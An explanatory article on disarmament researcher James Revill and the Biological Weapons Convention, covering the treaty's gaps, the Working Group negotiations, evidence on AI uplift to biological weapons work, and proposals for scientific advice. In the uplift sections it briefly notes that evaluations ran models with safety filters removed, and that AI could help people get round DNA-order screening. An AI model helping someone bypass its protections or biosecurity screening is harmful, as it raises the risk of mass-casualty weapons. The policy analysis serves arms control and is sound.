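# James Revill on artificial intelligence and biological weapons

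## James Revill and the treaty he works on

James Revill researches the control of biological and chemical weapons. He works in Geneva at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), where he heads two programmes, one on weapons of mass destruction and one on space security. For two decades he has written on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty that has banned biological and toxin weapons since 1975. He came to artificial intelligence late in that work. No title on the University of Sussex's *James Revill* page, which lists his publications up to 2022, mentions it. Artificial intelligence now raises questions he had already asked about earlier technologies: how much a new tool helps someone who wants a biological weapon, how a treaty from the 1970s can keep up with new technology, and whether new tools can help check that states comply.

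Revill wrote his doctoral thesis at the University of Bradford on the evolution of the BWC. His UNIDIR staff profile, *James Revill*, also lists research fellowships at the Bradford Disarmament Research Centre, at the Landau Network Volta Centre in Italy and with the Harvard Sussex Programme, a group at the University of Sussex that studies chemical and biological weapons. In the earliest article on the Sussex list, from 2006, he and Malcolm Dando proposed an oath for life scientists, modelled on the Hippocratic oath, to teach them about dual-use research, which has peaceful purposes but could also be used for weapons. He later studied the practical skill that weapons work requires, how people frame chemical and biological risks, and how the treaty itself works.

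UNIDIR was founded in 1980. The Geneva Internet Platform describes it as an autonomous institute within the United Nations that relies on voluntary funding, and a United Nations report on its work notes that a Board of Trustees endorses its research agenda. Revill's programme, according to UNIDIR's *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, identifies policy options for verifying treaties and runs a database of national measures to implement the BWC. A researcher in this position can brief diplomats, suggest an idea that no government is yet willing to propose, or say publicly that a proposal will not work. He cannot commit a state to anything or take part in the decisions of the treaty's members.

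The institute also publishes a good deal of work on the BWC by other writers. Lopez Conte (2026), in *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention*, reports on meetings the institute convened on scientific advice and practical tools. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that efforts to strengthen the treaty must cover the full range of threats, from AI-enabled risks to attacks on agriculture and materiel. Neither text is evidence of Revill's own views, though he may well agree with both.

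### What the treaty bans

The BWC prohibits its members from developing, producing, acquiring, transferring or stockpiling biological and toxin weapons. It was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction (United Nations, *On 50-Year Mark, Secretary-General Urges 9 States to Join Biological Weapons Convention*). Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, counts 189 members and lists Israel, Egypt and Syria among the countries that have not signed or ratified the treaty.

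The BWC does not explicitly ban the use of biological weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* attributes the omission to the negotiators' reluctance to duplicate the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which already prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons. Later review conferences, which members hold about every five years, settled that the first article of the BWC also covers use.

That first article defines the ban by purpose, a rule analysts call the general purpose criterion. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on BWC meetings since 2006, explains in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that everything relevant to the treaty is prohibited unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, and in types and quantities that fit that purpose. A laboratory may therefore keep a small stock of anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but a plant may not dry the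 same bacteria by the kilogram if no vaccine or other peaceful work accounts for them.

Neither half of the rule depends on where an agent came from or how it was made, so the ban needs no amendment to cover AI. If an AI system proposes a toxin that has never existed in nature, anyone who produces it as a weapon breaks the same rule as someone who grows anthrax for that purpose. Revill writes in *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance* (2024) that this approach has "future-proofed the prohibition" against changes in science and technology. *The INTENT Framework* (2025), a policy paper on how to define biological weapons, reaches the same conclusion and advises against any new definition.

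The drawback is that purpose is hard to observe, because vaccine and weapons programmes use much of the same equipment and many of the same organisms. According to *The INTENT Framework*, the treaty's main weakness is that it has no means of verifying compliance, because it is so hard to prove that someone intends harm. That explanation for the lack of verification seems too quick, because defining a ban by purpose does not by itself rule out inspection. As Revill points out, the Chemical Weapons Convention uses a similar definition by intent but still has inspectors, because its drafters added lists of chemicals and threshold quantities that inspectors can use to decide where to look. Such lists are harder to draw up for biology.

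### What the treaty lacks

According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres said on 7 December 2026 that the BWC lacks a permanent body to assess science and technology, a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, and any way to verify compliance. The lack of verification is the oldest complaint. Negotiations on a verification protocol collapsed in 2001, and members did not seriously take up the subject again for two decades. For now, a member with doubts about another can ask for consultations, and members have agreed to exchange yearly reports on laboratories, outbreaks and related matters, called confidence-building measures.

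Revill's article puts the treaty's whole budget for 2023 at $2.1 million, which paid for the meetings and a four-person Implementation Support Unit. The unit organises the meetings, handles the yearly reports, helps members carry out the treaty and tries to bring in new ones. He notes that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons spent more than $32 million on verification and inspections alone in 2022, about fifteen times the BWC's entire budget. The International Atomic Energy Agency allocated more than $166 million to nuclear verification.

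The treaty has had some effect. Guthrie, in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), grants that the BWC lacks institutions and verification, but gives it a major part of the credit for biological weapons never becoming as widespread as many commentators had feared. How much credit it deserves is hard to establish, since the weapons are also difficult to make and of doubtful military use.

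### The Working Group

The current attempt to fill these gaps began at the Ninth Review Conference, which met from 28 November to 16 December 2022. Littlewood and Lentzos (2024), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, list Russia's charges of biological weapons activity by the United States and Ukraine among the events that led members to return to the idea of verification. According to *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2024), a paper from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), members could not agree on the usual article-by-article review because they disagreed about how to reflect such allegations. The members did agree on a forward-looking section, which set up the Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention.

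The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) reproduces the mandate. The group is to develop measures, including possible legally binding ones, on seven topics:

- international cooperation and assistance in peaceful biology
- scientific and technological developments
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national implementation
- assistance, response and preparedness
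- organisation and finance

The group was also asked to recommend how to establish two standing mechanisms, one for cooperation and one for scientific advice. All members may take part and all decisions require consensus, so a single government can block the report. The conference gave the group fifteen working days a year from 2023 to 2026 and urged it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible.

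When the Working Group's Seventh Session opened in December 2025, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned that failure to agree then would probably delay any measures until 2028 at the earliest, according to Guthrie's *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2025). Members did not reach agreement. They added a session in February 2026 and halved the August session to offset it.

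By the end of that August session the text looked nearly complete. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) gives the secretariat's figure: delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft, either formally or in informal consultations. The figure flatters the state of the talks. Delegates accept each paragraph on the assumption that they will later accept the whole, and if the whole fails they owe nothing to the parts. At the start of the August session several delegations declined to confirm in the formal meeting wording that had passed in informal ones. The open passages were also among the hardest. David Stiefel and Gabrielle Essix, in NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), single out transfer controls, where some states want easier access to biological materials and know-how and others insist on their right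 to refuse exports. (NTI is the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation.)

Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, while the vast majority broadly supported the draft. But his own daily reports show that in August the United States was the only delegation to resist letting donors outside the membership, such as the European Union, pay into the cooperation fund.

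The tenth and last session under the mandate opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five working days to finish. Guterres addressed it by video. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*, he said that AI and other innovations were making biology's destructive power easier to obtain and faster to release. He urged the delegates to reach consensus that week so that the report could go to the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. His message included no measurement of AI's effect. The group had not yet adopted its report on the opening day.

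Even full agreement would leave the treaty without inspectors. The two mechanisms address the first two gaps that Guterres named. On the third, Guthrie found a clear consensus in February 2026 that the review conference should create another open-ended working group, this one on compliance and verification. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". Guthrie heard individual delegates wonder whether another forum might suit the work better, and he thought the Geneva Protocol would be an obvious candidate.

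### Two kinds of AI system

The group's chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, opened the August session by pointing to reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses unknown in nature. Much of the public alarm has been about a different kind of AI system, chatbots that could coach a would-be terrorist.

A large language model learns from text and produces words or code. It could help a weapon-maker by finding, explaining and organising knowledge, such as which papers matter, what a protocol means, or why an experiment may have failed. The main concern is that, because anyone can question such a system in ordinary language, it might bring work that used to require scientific training within reach of more people. Filippa Lentzos, Jez Littlewood, Hailey Wingo and Alberto Muti set out this concern in "Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons" (Bulletin of the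 Atomic Scientists, 2024). They answered that much of the information was already on the internet, and that handling living organisms takes skills that information alone does not supply. They wrote about the chatbots of 2024, which were far weaker than those of late 2026.

A biological design tool learns from biological data, such as genetic sequences and protein structures. The user specifies a property, such as binding to a certain target, and the tool proposes molecules or sequences that may have it. The concern here is more about what a capable team could make than about how many people could make a weapon. Lentzos and colleagues mention new toxic compounds, harmful proteins and changes that make a pathogen more dangerous, and add that scientists still have to test the proposals experimentally. Such tools also make any control based on a list harder to rely on. Revill warns in his 2024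 article that a list of agents for verification will always have gaps where new agents are missing, and design tools can be used to produce such agents.

A study showing that a chatbot gives novices little help would be almost no evidence about design tools, and vice versa. But the distinction between chatbots and design tools is getting harder to maintain. NTI describes AI agents for the life sciences that read the literature, form hypotheses, design experiments and interpret the results, and that are beginning to connect to laboratory equipment and robots. Such an agent could let someone use a design tool without knowing how to run it.

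### Writings and talks

Revill often writes with others, and a joint paper does not show which of its authors contributed which argument. These are the works that bear most directly on AI, the treaty and verification:

- 2014: "Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime", with Catherine Jefferson.
- 2017: "Could gene editing tools such as CRISPR be used as a biological weapon?", alone.
- 2017: "'We're doomed!'", a book chapter on how people frame the risks of chemical and biological weapons, with Giulio Mancini.
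- 2017: "Compliance revisited", alone.
- 2018: "Changes in science and technology since VEREX", alone. VEREX was the group of experts that studied verification for BWC members in the early 1990s.
- 2020: "Advances in science and technology in the life sciences", a UNIDIR report on what such advances mean for biosecurity and arms control, with Kelsey Lane Warmbrod and Nancy Connell.
- June 2021: "Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention", with Alisha Anand and Giacomo Persi Paoli.
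- March 2024: "How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance", alone. It names AI once, beside genome editing, as a capability that continues to accelerate.
- After 2022: "The BWC Working Group: Advancing Discussion Around Compliance and Verification", a chapter in *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention*, alone.
- Undated: "Building A More Secure World", a talk that the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. James Revill, Ph.D* announces under his present UNIDIR title.

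## How far AI makes biological weapons easier to obtain

Readers have to piece together Revill's view of how much AI helps a would-be weapon-maker from three works he signed, none of them mainly about AI. A sceptical 2024 article by Lentzos and colleagues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is close to his thinking at several points, but he did not write it.

### What Revill has signed

The earliest of the three works, Revill and Jefferson's *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime* (2014), is about the practical skill that people gain by doing and by working with others. A written method can list the steps for growing cells, but it is much worse at conveying what a healthy culture looks like, or what to change when one dies for no obvious reason. Revill and Jefferson accepted that information and communications technology had partly eroded tacit knowledge as a barrier to making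 biological weapons. They also argued that analysts who neglect tacit knowledge misjudge the difficulties that weapons programmes have run into, and so get a distorted picture of the threat. A chatbot could erode that barrier further, and the disagreement today is largely about how far.

Warmbrod, Revill and Connell discuss AI in *Advances in Science and Technology in the Life Sciences* (2020), a UNIDIR report published two years before ChatGPT was released. They treat AI as a way of finding patterns in biological data, and they are interested in how it combines with other technologies. Sequencing supplies the data, and the cost of reading a million bases of DNA fell from about $1 million in 2003 to one cent in 2019. Machine learning finds patterns in the data, and scientists can act on them with gene editing and synthesis.

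Warmbrod and colleagues' most specific warning is about protein engineering, where machine learning could help identify toxins, or molecules that regulate the body, for hostile use. They also worry that automation reduces human oversight, and that large collections of genomes could reveal which populations are more susceptible to an infection. Some of this is very speculative, such as the entry "Mind control" for AI combined with neuroscience in a table of possible consequences. But they do not think hostile use is inevitable, and they expect that significant biological weapons "will still likely require considerable resources and expertise".

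In a March 2024 article about verification that he wrote alone, however, Revill said that AI, genome editing and other capabilities were putting "ever more powerful technologies in the hands of a growing number of actors". He used the remark to introduce the article and offered no evidence for it there.

The three works are compatible, because access to a powerful technology is not enough to produce a weapon. Many more people can now use a gene-editing kit or a chatbot, but most of them still lack the skill, equipment and colleagues that a weapons programme needs. The number of capable actors can therefore grow and still be small. None of the three works estimates how fast it might grow. "Considerable" expertise might mean a dozen specialists or one good graduate student, and a government would prepare very differently for the two.

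### The sceptical argument of 2024

Lentzos and colleagues were responding to headlines about sophisticated weapons being within reach of anyone malicious. Two episodes in 2023 had added to the alarm. OpenAI had tested its model GPT-4 and judged that its information would be most useful to people without formal scientific training. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had asked chatbots about causing a pandemic, and within an hour they had a list of candidate pathogens and advice on how to obtain them.

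Revill and his three co-authors argue that much, perhaps all, of the information chatbots give about biological weapons was already available to anyone with above-average search skills, so a chatbot helps only if it adds to what the internet already offers. Models also make mistakes and oversimplify. The biological data they learn from are patchy, partly because licences, security rules and private ownership restrict access to some of them. The co-authors cite a British intelligence assessment from July 2023 that put AI at the level of an extremely junior analyst.

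Lentzos and colleagues' central point is that living organisms are less predictable than the materials in a nuclear weapon. Organisms evolve and respond to handling and to their surroundings at every stage, from the first culture to use, so anyone developing a weapon from them faces a long period of trial and error. Lentzos and colleagues conclude that the skill gained this way is a greater barrier than the materials, many of which have legitimate commercial uses.

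They also argue from history that if biological weapons were easy to make, more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded. Use has been rare, and non-state attacks have been basic, such as a cult's contamination of salad bars. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had far more money but still failed with biology, after acquiring the wrong strain and contaminating its own fermenters. This history is good evidence of how hard biological weapons have been to make, but weaker evidence of how hard they would be to make with AI, because past attempts failed for lack of skill and AI may supply some of it.

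The last step concerns intentions and organisations. Violent groups and governments choose weapons for political and social reasons, and a better search tool does not give them a motive. The four authors called the risk hypothetical but did not dismiss it. They asked for a more structured assessment and thought AI as it then stood was unlikely to increase the use of biological weapons over the next few years, a period that has not yet ended.

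### The case for greater concern

People who are more worried answer that a chatbot can help with tacit knowledge in a way that a search engine cannot. A beginner can describe a failed experiment, upload a photograph of it and ask what went wrong. Written instructions do not give this kind of help, which is roughly what an apprentice gets from an experienced colleague.

They also point to design tools, which could make the worst possible harm greater. Richard Moulange, a researcher at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that scientists had used AI to design the genomes of bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The most unusual was about 7 per cent different from anything known in nature. The designed viruses worked in the laboratory, and by Moulange's account they outperformed the best natural ones. The next section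 of the interview is headed "The end of the 'tacit knowledge' barrier", which directly challenges Revill and Jefferson's view.

Another argument is that AI helps people with some real training the most. It assumes that a person's chance of success rises with expertise along an S-shaped curve. Complete beginners are on the flat part at the bottom, where a little help still leaves them failing, and leading specialists are on the flat part at the top, with little left to gain. The same help makes the largest difference in the middle, where the curve is steepest. If this is right, a study of beginners will miss most of the effect.

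NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* adds that AI could weaken defences as well as help attackers, for example by making outbreaks harder to detect or medical treatments less effective. This matters for the historical argument because states may have neglected biological weapons partly because they doubted their usefulness, and weaker defences could reduce that doubt.

### A laboratory trial with beginners

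The best evidence on beginners comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their usual safety filters.

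The participants had no instruction beyond safety training and a session on using language models. They received a goal for each of five tasks and an inventory that included irrelevant materials. Together the tasks modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three tasks at the core of that process. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group, who did not have them (6.6 per cent). Because just nine people succeeded, the comparison can rule out only a very large effect. The confidence interval for the language-model group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times it.

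The results for partial progress are more informative. The group with language models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of them succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. In a later, unplanned analysis, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies a beginner's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95 per cent range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may give no benefit, though a modest benefit is more likely.

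The chat logs help to explain why the gain was small. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but often gave wrong answers about molecular cloning, where participants needed specific DNA sequences and matching reagents. People with language models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but they asked for the right ones about as often as everyone else. Heavier users did no better in cell culture than lighter users, and over the eight weeks participants with language models came to think less of the models' help.

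Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, which fits what Revill and Jefferson wrote in 2014. A video of someone working at a bench shows part of the skill that text leaves out, and such videos were lowering the barrier before chatbots existed.

The internet group's result also counts against relying heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Five people with minimal laboratory experience completed the core tasks in eight weeks without any AI. They had a good laboratory and no need to hide, and the tasks fall far short of making a weapon, which someone would still have to produce in quantity and deliver. Even so, a small minority of beginners can get through the early stages faster than the 2024 article suggests.

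The models in the trial are now well behind the best ones. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI systems for biological risks, examined an unreleased model in April 2026 and found that it outscored every human expert on tests of biological knowledge. The comparison with an extremely junior analyst therefore no longer describes what models know. It is less clear how much a beginner can do with that knowledge. Models were already beating experts on some biology tests when Hong and colleagues ran their trial, but the gain in lab work was still modest. A repeat with the models of late 2026 might well show a larger gain.

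### People with scientific training

In Anthropic's tests, the uplift its models give to people with doctorates has grown quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them little, Claude Opus 4 gave them a meaningful amount, and with Claude Opus 4.5 they nearly reached the level the company had set in advance as critical.

According to *Bio hazards*, an article on the evidence about uplift, Anthropic later found that its Mythos and Opus models let PhD-level experts work much faster and write better protocols for complex virological experiments than experts who had only the internet. Yet every protocol contained critical errors that would have made the experiment fail.

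Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor at George Mason University who collected oral histories of cold-war weapons programmes, says in the same article that someone who needs a model's help cannot tell when its advice is bad. The problem is worst for beginners. A trained virologist is more likely to spot a flawed step, or to run the experiment, see it fail and correct it. Errors in a model's advice are therefore less of an obstacle to a competent team than to an amateur, although each correction takes time and materials.

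These trials are weaker evidence than the one with beginners because Anthropic was testing its own products, and a better written plan does not show that an experiment would succeed. They do count against a claim from 2024, at least for people with training. Lentzos and colleagues doubted that chatbots added much to what a capable person could find online, but Anthropic made that comparison and found a substantial gain.

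The companies now act as though the risk is real. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as having High capability in biology and chemistry, a category in OpenAI's safety framework, and describes extra safeguards to match. The rating is a precaution and is only weak evidence of how large the uplift is. SecureBio, like Hong and colleagues, tested models with their filters switched off, so the results show what a model could do for someone who had got round its protections, and an ordinary user should get less help.

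### Designed proteins and viruses

The 2020 report's warning about protein engineering has held up well. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, from mid-2026, found that a general-purpose language model reproduced published biological AI tools and carried out protein-design workflows.

Such a workflow produces a design on a computer, and the protein may not work when someone makes it. Even a protein that binds its target may be harmless, as many medicines also bind to targets in the body. A toxin also has to reach the right part of the body intact and do damage there. SecureBio's result does not show that the model can design a protein that does both.

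The result matters more for access, because a model could run design tools for someone who has never learned to use them. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Moulange expects people to work this way in the near future. The same article notes that most biological design tools are open source and lack guardrails. Filtering a chatbot's answers gives a company no control over tools that anyone can download and run.

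Viruses are harder to design than single proteins, and expert opinion on the problem from early 2024 has dated quickly. That February, 38 participants from 32 countries met in Trieste to consider AI and the BWC. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024) reports that they listed, as one limit of the tools, that protein design did not scale up to systems as complex as viruses and microbes. The AI-designed bacteriophages have since passed that limit, but only in the easiest case. Moulange himself calls this a "very narrow subdomain of biology". Bacteriophages do not infect people, and success with their small genomes does not show that AI could design a working human virus.

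Another point from Trieste has held up better. Turning the digital outputs of AI tools into biological material takes laboratories, production equipment and technically skilled people. Robots also require skilled people to program and maintain them. The InterAcademy Partnership report describes this as "reskilling" some scientists.

Many designs also require DNA made to order by a company, which can refuse the order. Warmbrod and colleagues reported in 2020 that about 80 per cent of gene-synthesis providers belonged to a consortium that screens both orders and customers. The rest had made no such commitment, and NTI now warns that AI could help people get round the screening. The protection this step gives therefore depends on policy as well as biology.

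### Motive and organisation

Uplift trials cannot measure whether anyone wants a biological weapon or could sustain a programme for years. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative*, published by the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, addresses the second question. It argues that analysts overrate explicit knowledge and underrate the work of integrating the stages of development. The trial with beginners supports this to some extent. Participants with language models got further on individual steps, but no more of them completed the core sequence than of those without.

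The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* points out that AI's usefulness varies with the stage of development and with what the people involved can already do. By that reasoning, a state programme with its own laboratories would gain the most from design tools and have the least need for a chatbot. The United States government stated in April 2025 that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes. Public debate about lone terrorists using chatbots can draw attention away from these state programmes.

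When the Trieste meeting took place, nobody had reported a concrete attempt to develop a biological weapon with AI. Vogel still calls the possibility distant in *AI and bio threat assessments*, written after July 2025. That description fits an isolated beginner better than a trained team, for whom AI already speeds up planning and design. Revill, Warmbrod and Connell judged in 2020 that a significant biological weapon takes considerable resources and expertise. It still does, but AI can now supply more of that expertise to people who already have some. If some of Revill's "growing number of actors" do make biological weapons, the first are more likely to be small groups of trained scientists than amateurs.

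## How the treaty should keep up with science

How much AI helps a weapon-maker depends on the tool, the user and the year, so BWC members who respond to one alarming result at a time will often respond to the wrong one. Lentzos and colleagues called in 2024 for a more structured assessment of the risk. Revill has worked since at least 2010 on how members could organise such assessments of science in general.

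The treaty's twelfth article already requires review conferences to take new science into account, and members have also held yearly expert meetings between conferences. Those meetings worked badly. Members fixed the topics as much as five years ahead. A list fixed in December 2022, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT, would have run until 2027. Non-specialists and policy arguments also took up too much of the discussion, and states did not get answers to their specific questions.

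### Revill's work on science reviews

In 1980 Argentina proposed a periodic evaluation of science, and in 1986 the Soviet Union, Hungary and East Germany proposed a group of scientific experts. By the time Revill took up the subject, governments had several rival plans. A 2011 paper from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, lists four: an agenda item at annual meetings (India), a work stream in a new task group (the United Kingdom), a working group (Australia, Japan and New Zealand) and an open-ended committee (South Africa). It also cites a discussion paper on science reviews that Revill and Caitríona McLeish presented in December 2010 at a workshop held by Pugwash, an international association of scientists concerned with arms control. That month the American ambassador Laura Kennedy told members of the Biological Weapons Convention to decide what needs a mechanism would serve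 before designing one.

Revill returned to her question a decade later with two UNIDIR colleagues, Alisha Anand and Giacomo Persi Paoli. For *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2021), they examined 20 advisory bodies in other fields, interviewed 19 experts and surveyed the treaty's members. They asked who a review would be for, why states needed it and how anyone would use the results.

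Of the 183 members at the time, 42 answered the survey, and 39 of them called a review mechanism important or essential. The sample is not statistically representative, and governments that care about the subject were probably more likely to reply. Still, the InterAcademy Partnership observed before its 2024 trial that no member had openly opposed an advisory body.

The respondents agreed much less about what the body should do. Sixteen of 17 from the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mainly developing countries, thought it important or essential that the body consider international cooperation, compared with seven of 16 Western respondents. Some of the few governments that saw little need for a mechanism said it made no sense without verification, or before members had an institution for cooperation. Agreement on science advice therefore depends partly on older disputes about verification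 and cooperation.

Thirty-six respondents wanted the experts to provide analysis, and 32 wanted them to make recommendations. Revill and colleagues were cautious about recommendations, because scientists may not know the political background and national policy depends on more than technical facts.

### An open body, a small panel or both

An open body would let every member send experts, so its findings would be hard to dismiss as the opinion of a few rich countries. Some version of it was preferred by 12 survey respondents. But people without specialist knowledge would take up much of the time, as they did in the old expert meetings. Drafting would also be slow if every government had to accept the text. A small delegation would gain a seat but might have nobody with a machine learning background to fill it.

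Twenty-three respondents preferred a panel of limited size, which can study a question in more depth and write faster. The obvious model is the scientific advisory board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose 25 members, according to Lopez Conte, serve in a personal capacity for rotating terms. If a BWC panel were that size, at least 164 of the treaty's 189 member states would have no national on it, and a government that distrusted the selection could ignore the findings. The International Science Council (2025) therefore asks for broad geographic diversity and gender balance in any such panel.

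The two models can be combined in a hybrid, where an open body gathers information and narrows the topic before a small panel studies it. Revill and colleagues suggested that members consider such hybrids, and the mechanism now under negotiation in the Working Group is one, with an open-ended body and a smaller reporting committee. A hybrid keeps much of the legitimacy of an open meeting and much of the expertise of a panel, but it takes longer because each question passes through two bodies. If the open body must also approve the panel's report, governments could weaken what the experts wrote.

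### A trial run on AI

The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of about 150 science academies, tested the hybrid with the US National Academies. According to its account, *Proof of Concept Meeting on a BWC Scientific Advisory Body* (2024), the organisers chose AI as the topic after attention to machine learning surged in 2023. They started with a broad question and let the open body narrow it.

The open body met online on 14 November 2023, in two three-hour sessions timed for different parts of the world. More than 75 experts from 40 countries took part, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Advancing global biosecurity through AI discussions*. The Partnership's agenda, *Virtual Meeting on a Scientific Advisory Body* (2023), allowed 35 minutes each for discussing AI's benefits, discussing its risks and choosing the question for the small panel. Revill was the rapporteur for the morning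 session and had ten minutes to present his observations. Lentzos had the same role in the afternoon.

Revill's own opinions are hard to identify from the available record of the session. Digital Watch, a website on digital policy, has no transcript, only a summary that an AI system generated from the recording, with a warning about its accuracy. Several points listed under Revill's name are also listed under earlier speakers' names. Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, had said that AI models can give a false impression of cause and effect, and Kavita Berger of the US National Academies had described how unreliable biological data can be. Revill was probably summing up what they said. A remark about scoping papers, which define a question before experts study it, is more likely to be his own, since the summary also includes a response to it from another participant,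 Johannes Rosenstand.

The small panel met in Trieste in February 2024. The organisers picked its members for their scientific credentials and balanced the group across the five UN regions. Peter McGrath of the InterAcademy Partnership chaired, and Jonathan Forman of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory played the part of science adviser. The online meeting had covered AI and biosecurity, and the Trieste meeting added international cooperation, which most Non-Aligned governments had asked for in the 2021 survey. Two groups each discussed how AI could help or harm biotechnology, cooperation and security.

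The benefits the participants listed included faster vaccine development, earlier warning of outbreaks, and better screening of DNA orders. The risks they listed included new agents that are difficult to detect, easier access to known ones, and faked research papers that mislead governments about a threat. They thought AI-enabled protein design was immediately relevant to the treaty and that a temporary group of specialists could usefully examine it.

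The participants gave two opposite answers about how AI would affect cooperation. It could narrow the gap between rich and poor countries by making information easier to share, or widen it because poor countries lack the money and expertise to use AI well. The InterAcademy Partnership explains in its report on the meeting that the hopeful discussion had left out these drawbacks. A panel that assessed benefits and drawbacks together would have caught the omission.

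The participants made no recommendations and, apart from picking out protein design, hardly ranked the risks, so a government could learn little from the report about which AI risk to deal with first.

The trial was more useful as a test of procedure. Forman drafted the report overnight, and the organisers estimate that an established board would need about a month. They gave participants personal name tags to show that they attended as individuals. They also found that the topic required AI specialists and social scientists as well as biologists. InterAcademy Partnership staff and their partners concluded that each stage had made its own contribution, but they were judging their own exercise. According to the Trieste report, the small groups raised many of the same issues as the online meeting.

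The organisers had also invited everyone who took part, and nobody had to accept the text on behalf of a government. Experts from 32 countries agreed on a description of AI's risks and benefits in two days, but the trial could not test what would happen if a powerful member objected to it. Revill moderated an April 2024 webinar at which the organisers presented their results, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Releases Meeting Report*.

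### UNIDIR's briefings

UNIDIR and the treaty's Implementation Support Unit have been briefing members online about new technologies. The briefings are now part of the institute's Science and Technology Watchtower, which UNIDIR (2026) set up to identify emerging technologies and analyse what they mean for disarmament.

The session on 26 November 2025 dealt with AI tools for designing molecules and engineering organisms. UNIDIR's *How can the Biological Weapons Convention address the dual-use challenges* (2025) lists the speakers as Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe, Geoffrey Otim of SynBio Africa and Yensi Flores Bueso of University College Cork. The session on 5 February 2026 dealt with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. UNIDIR's *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026) lists Friederike Grosse-Holz of the EU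 AI Office, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, Brian Tse of Concordia AI and Cecil Abungu of the University of Cambridge. Clarissa Rios Rojas of the Implementation Support Unit moderated both sessions. Neither announcement mentions Revill.

Briefings of this kind are quick to arrange because no government has to approve the content. For the same reason, they carry little weight in a negotiation. Four speakers each give their own opinion, and a delegate who disagrees with all of them doesn't have to respond formally.

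### Whether AI crowds out other threats

The Trieste participants noted that traditional biological threats remain a concern and may offer easier routes to a weapon, and that worry about AI could draw attention away from preparing for them. That risk also supports Khotcholava's argument, in her UNIDIR commentary of 25 November 2026, for covering agriculture and materiel (military equipment and supplies) as well as AI. An attack on wheat or cattle could do great economic damage without infecting people, and would not need AI.

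Concerns about AI and about familiar diseases partly overlap, since AI can also help someone work with a well-known pathogen, and better disease surveillance is useful whatever the source of an outbreak. But diplomats have limited time, and a delegation that uses its two days of science meetings to discuss chatbots will have no time left in them for crop diseases.

A regular assessment could help by comparing threats by the same criteria at set intervals. One respondent to the 2021 survey suggested reviewing risks every year and national implementation every five years. But a scientific body might not compare threats this consistently. The organisers of the trial chose AI partly because it was widely discussed, and a real panel would also be drawn to popular topics.

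### Speed, companies and the choice of questions

A treaty that works by consensus changes far more slowly than AI. More than forty years after Argentina's proposal, members are still negotiating over an advisory body. The Trieste participants thought any approach to overseeing AI was unlikely to keep pace with new capabilities.

Most of that delay comes from creating the body. Once it existed, it could report often, and NTI notes that delegates made progress in August on reporting schedules and annual reports. According to Digital Watch, Anna Holmstrom said in the online session that if experts proposed a temporary group in January, members might not be able to establish it until their December meeting. A panel with the authority to set up its own groups would avoid that wait. Members would still need consensus to act on the panel's advice, so getting it sooner would not speed up their decisions.

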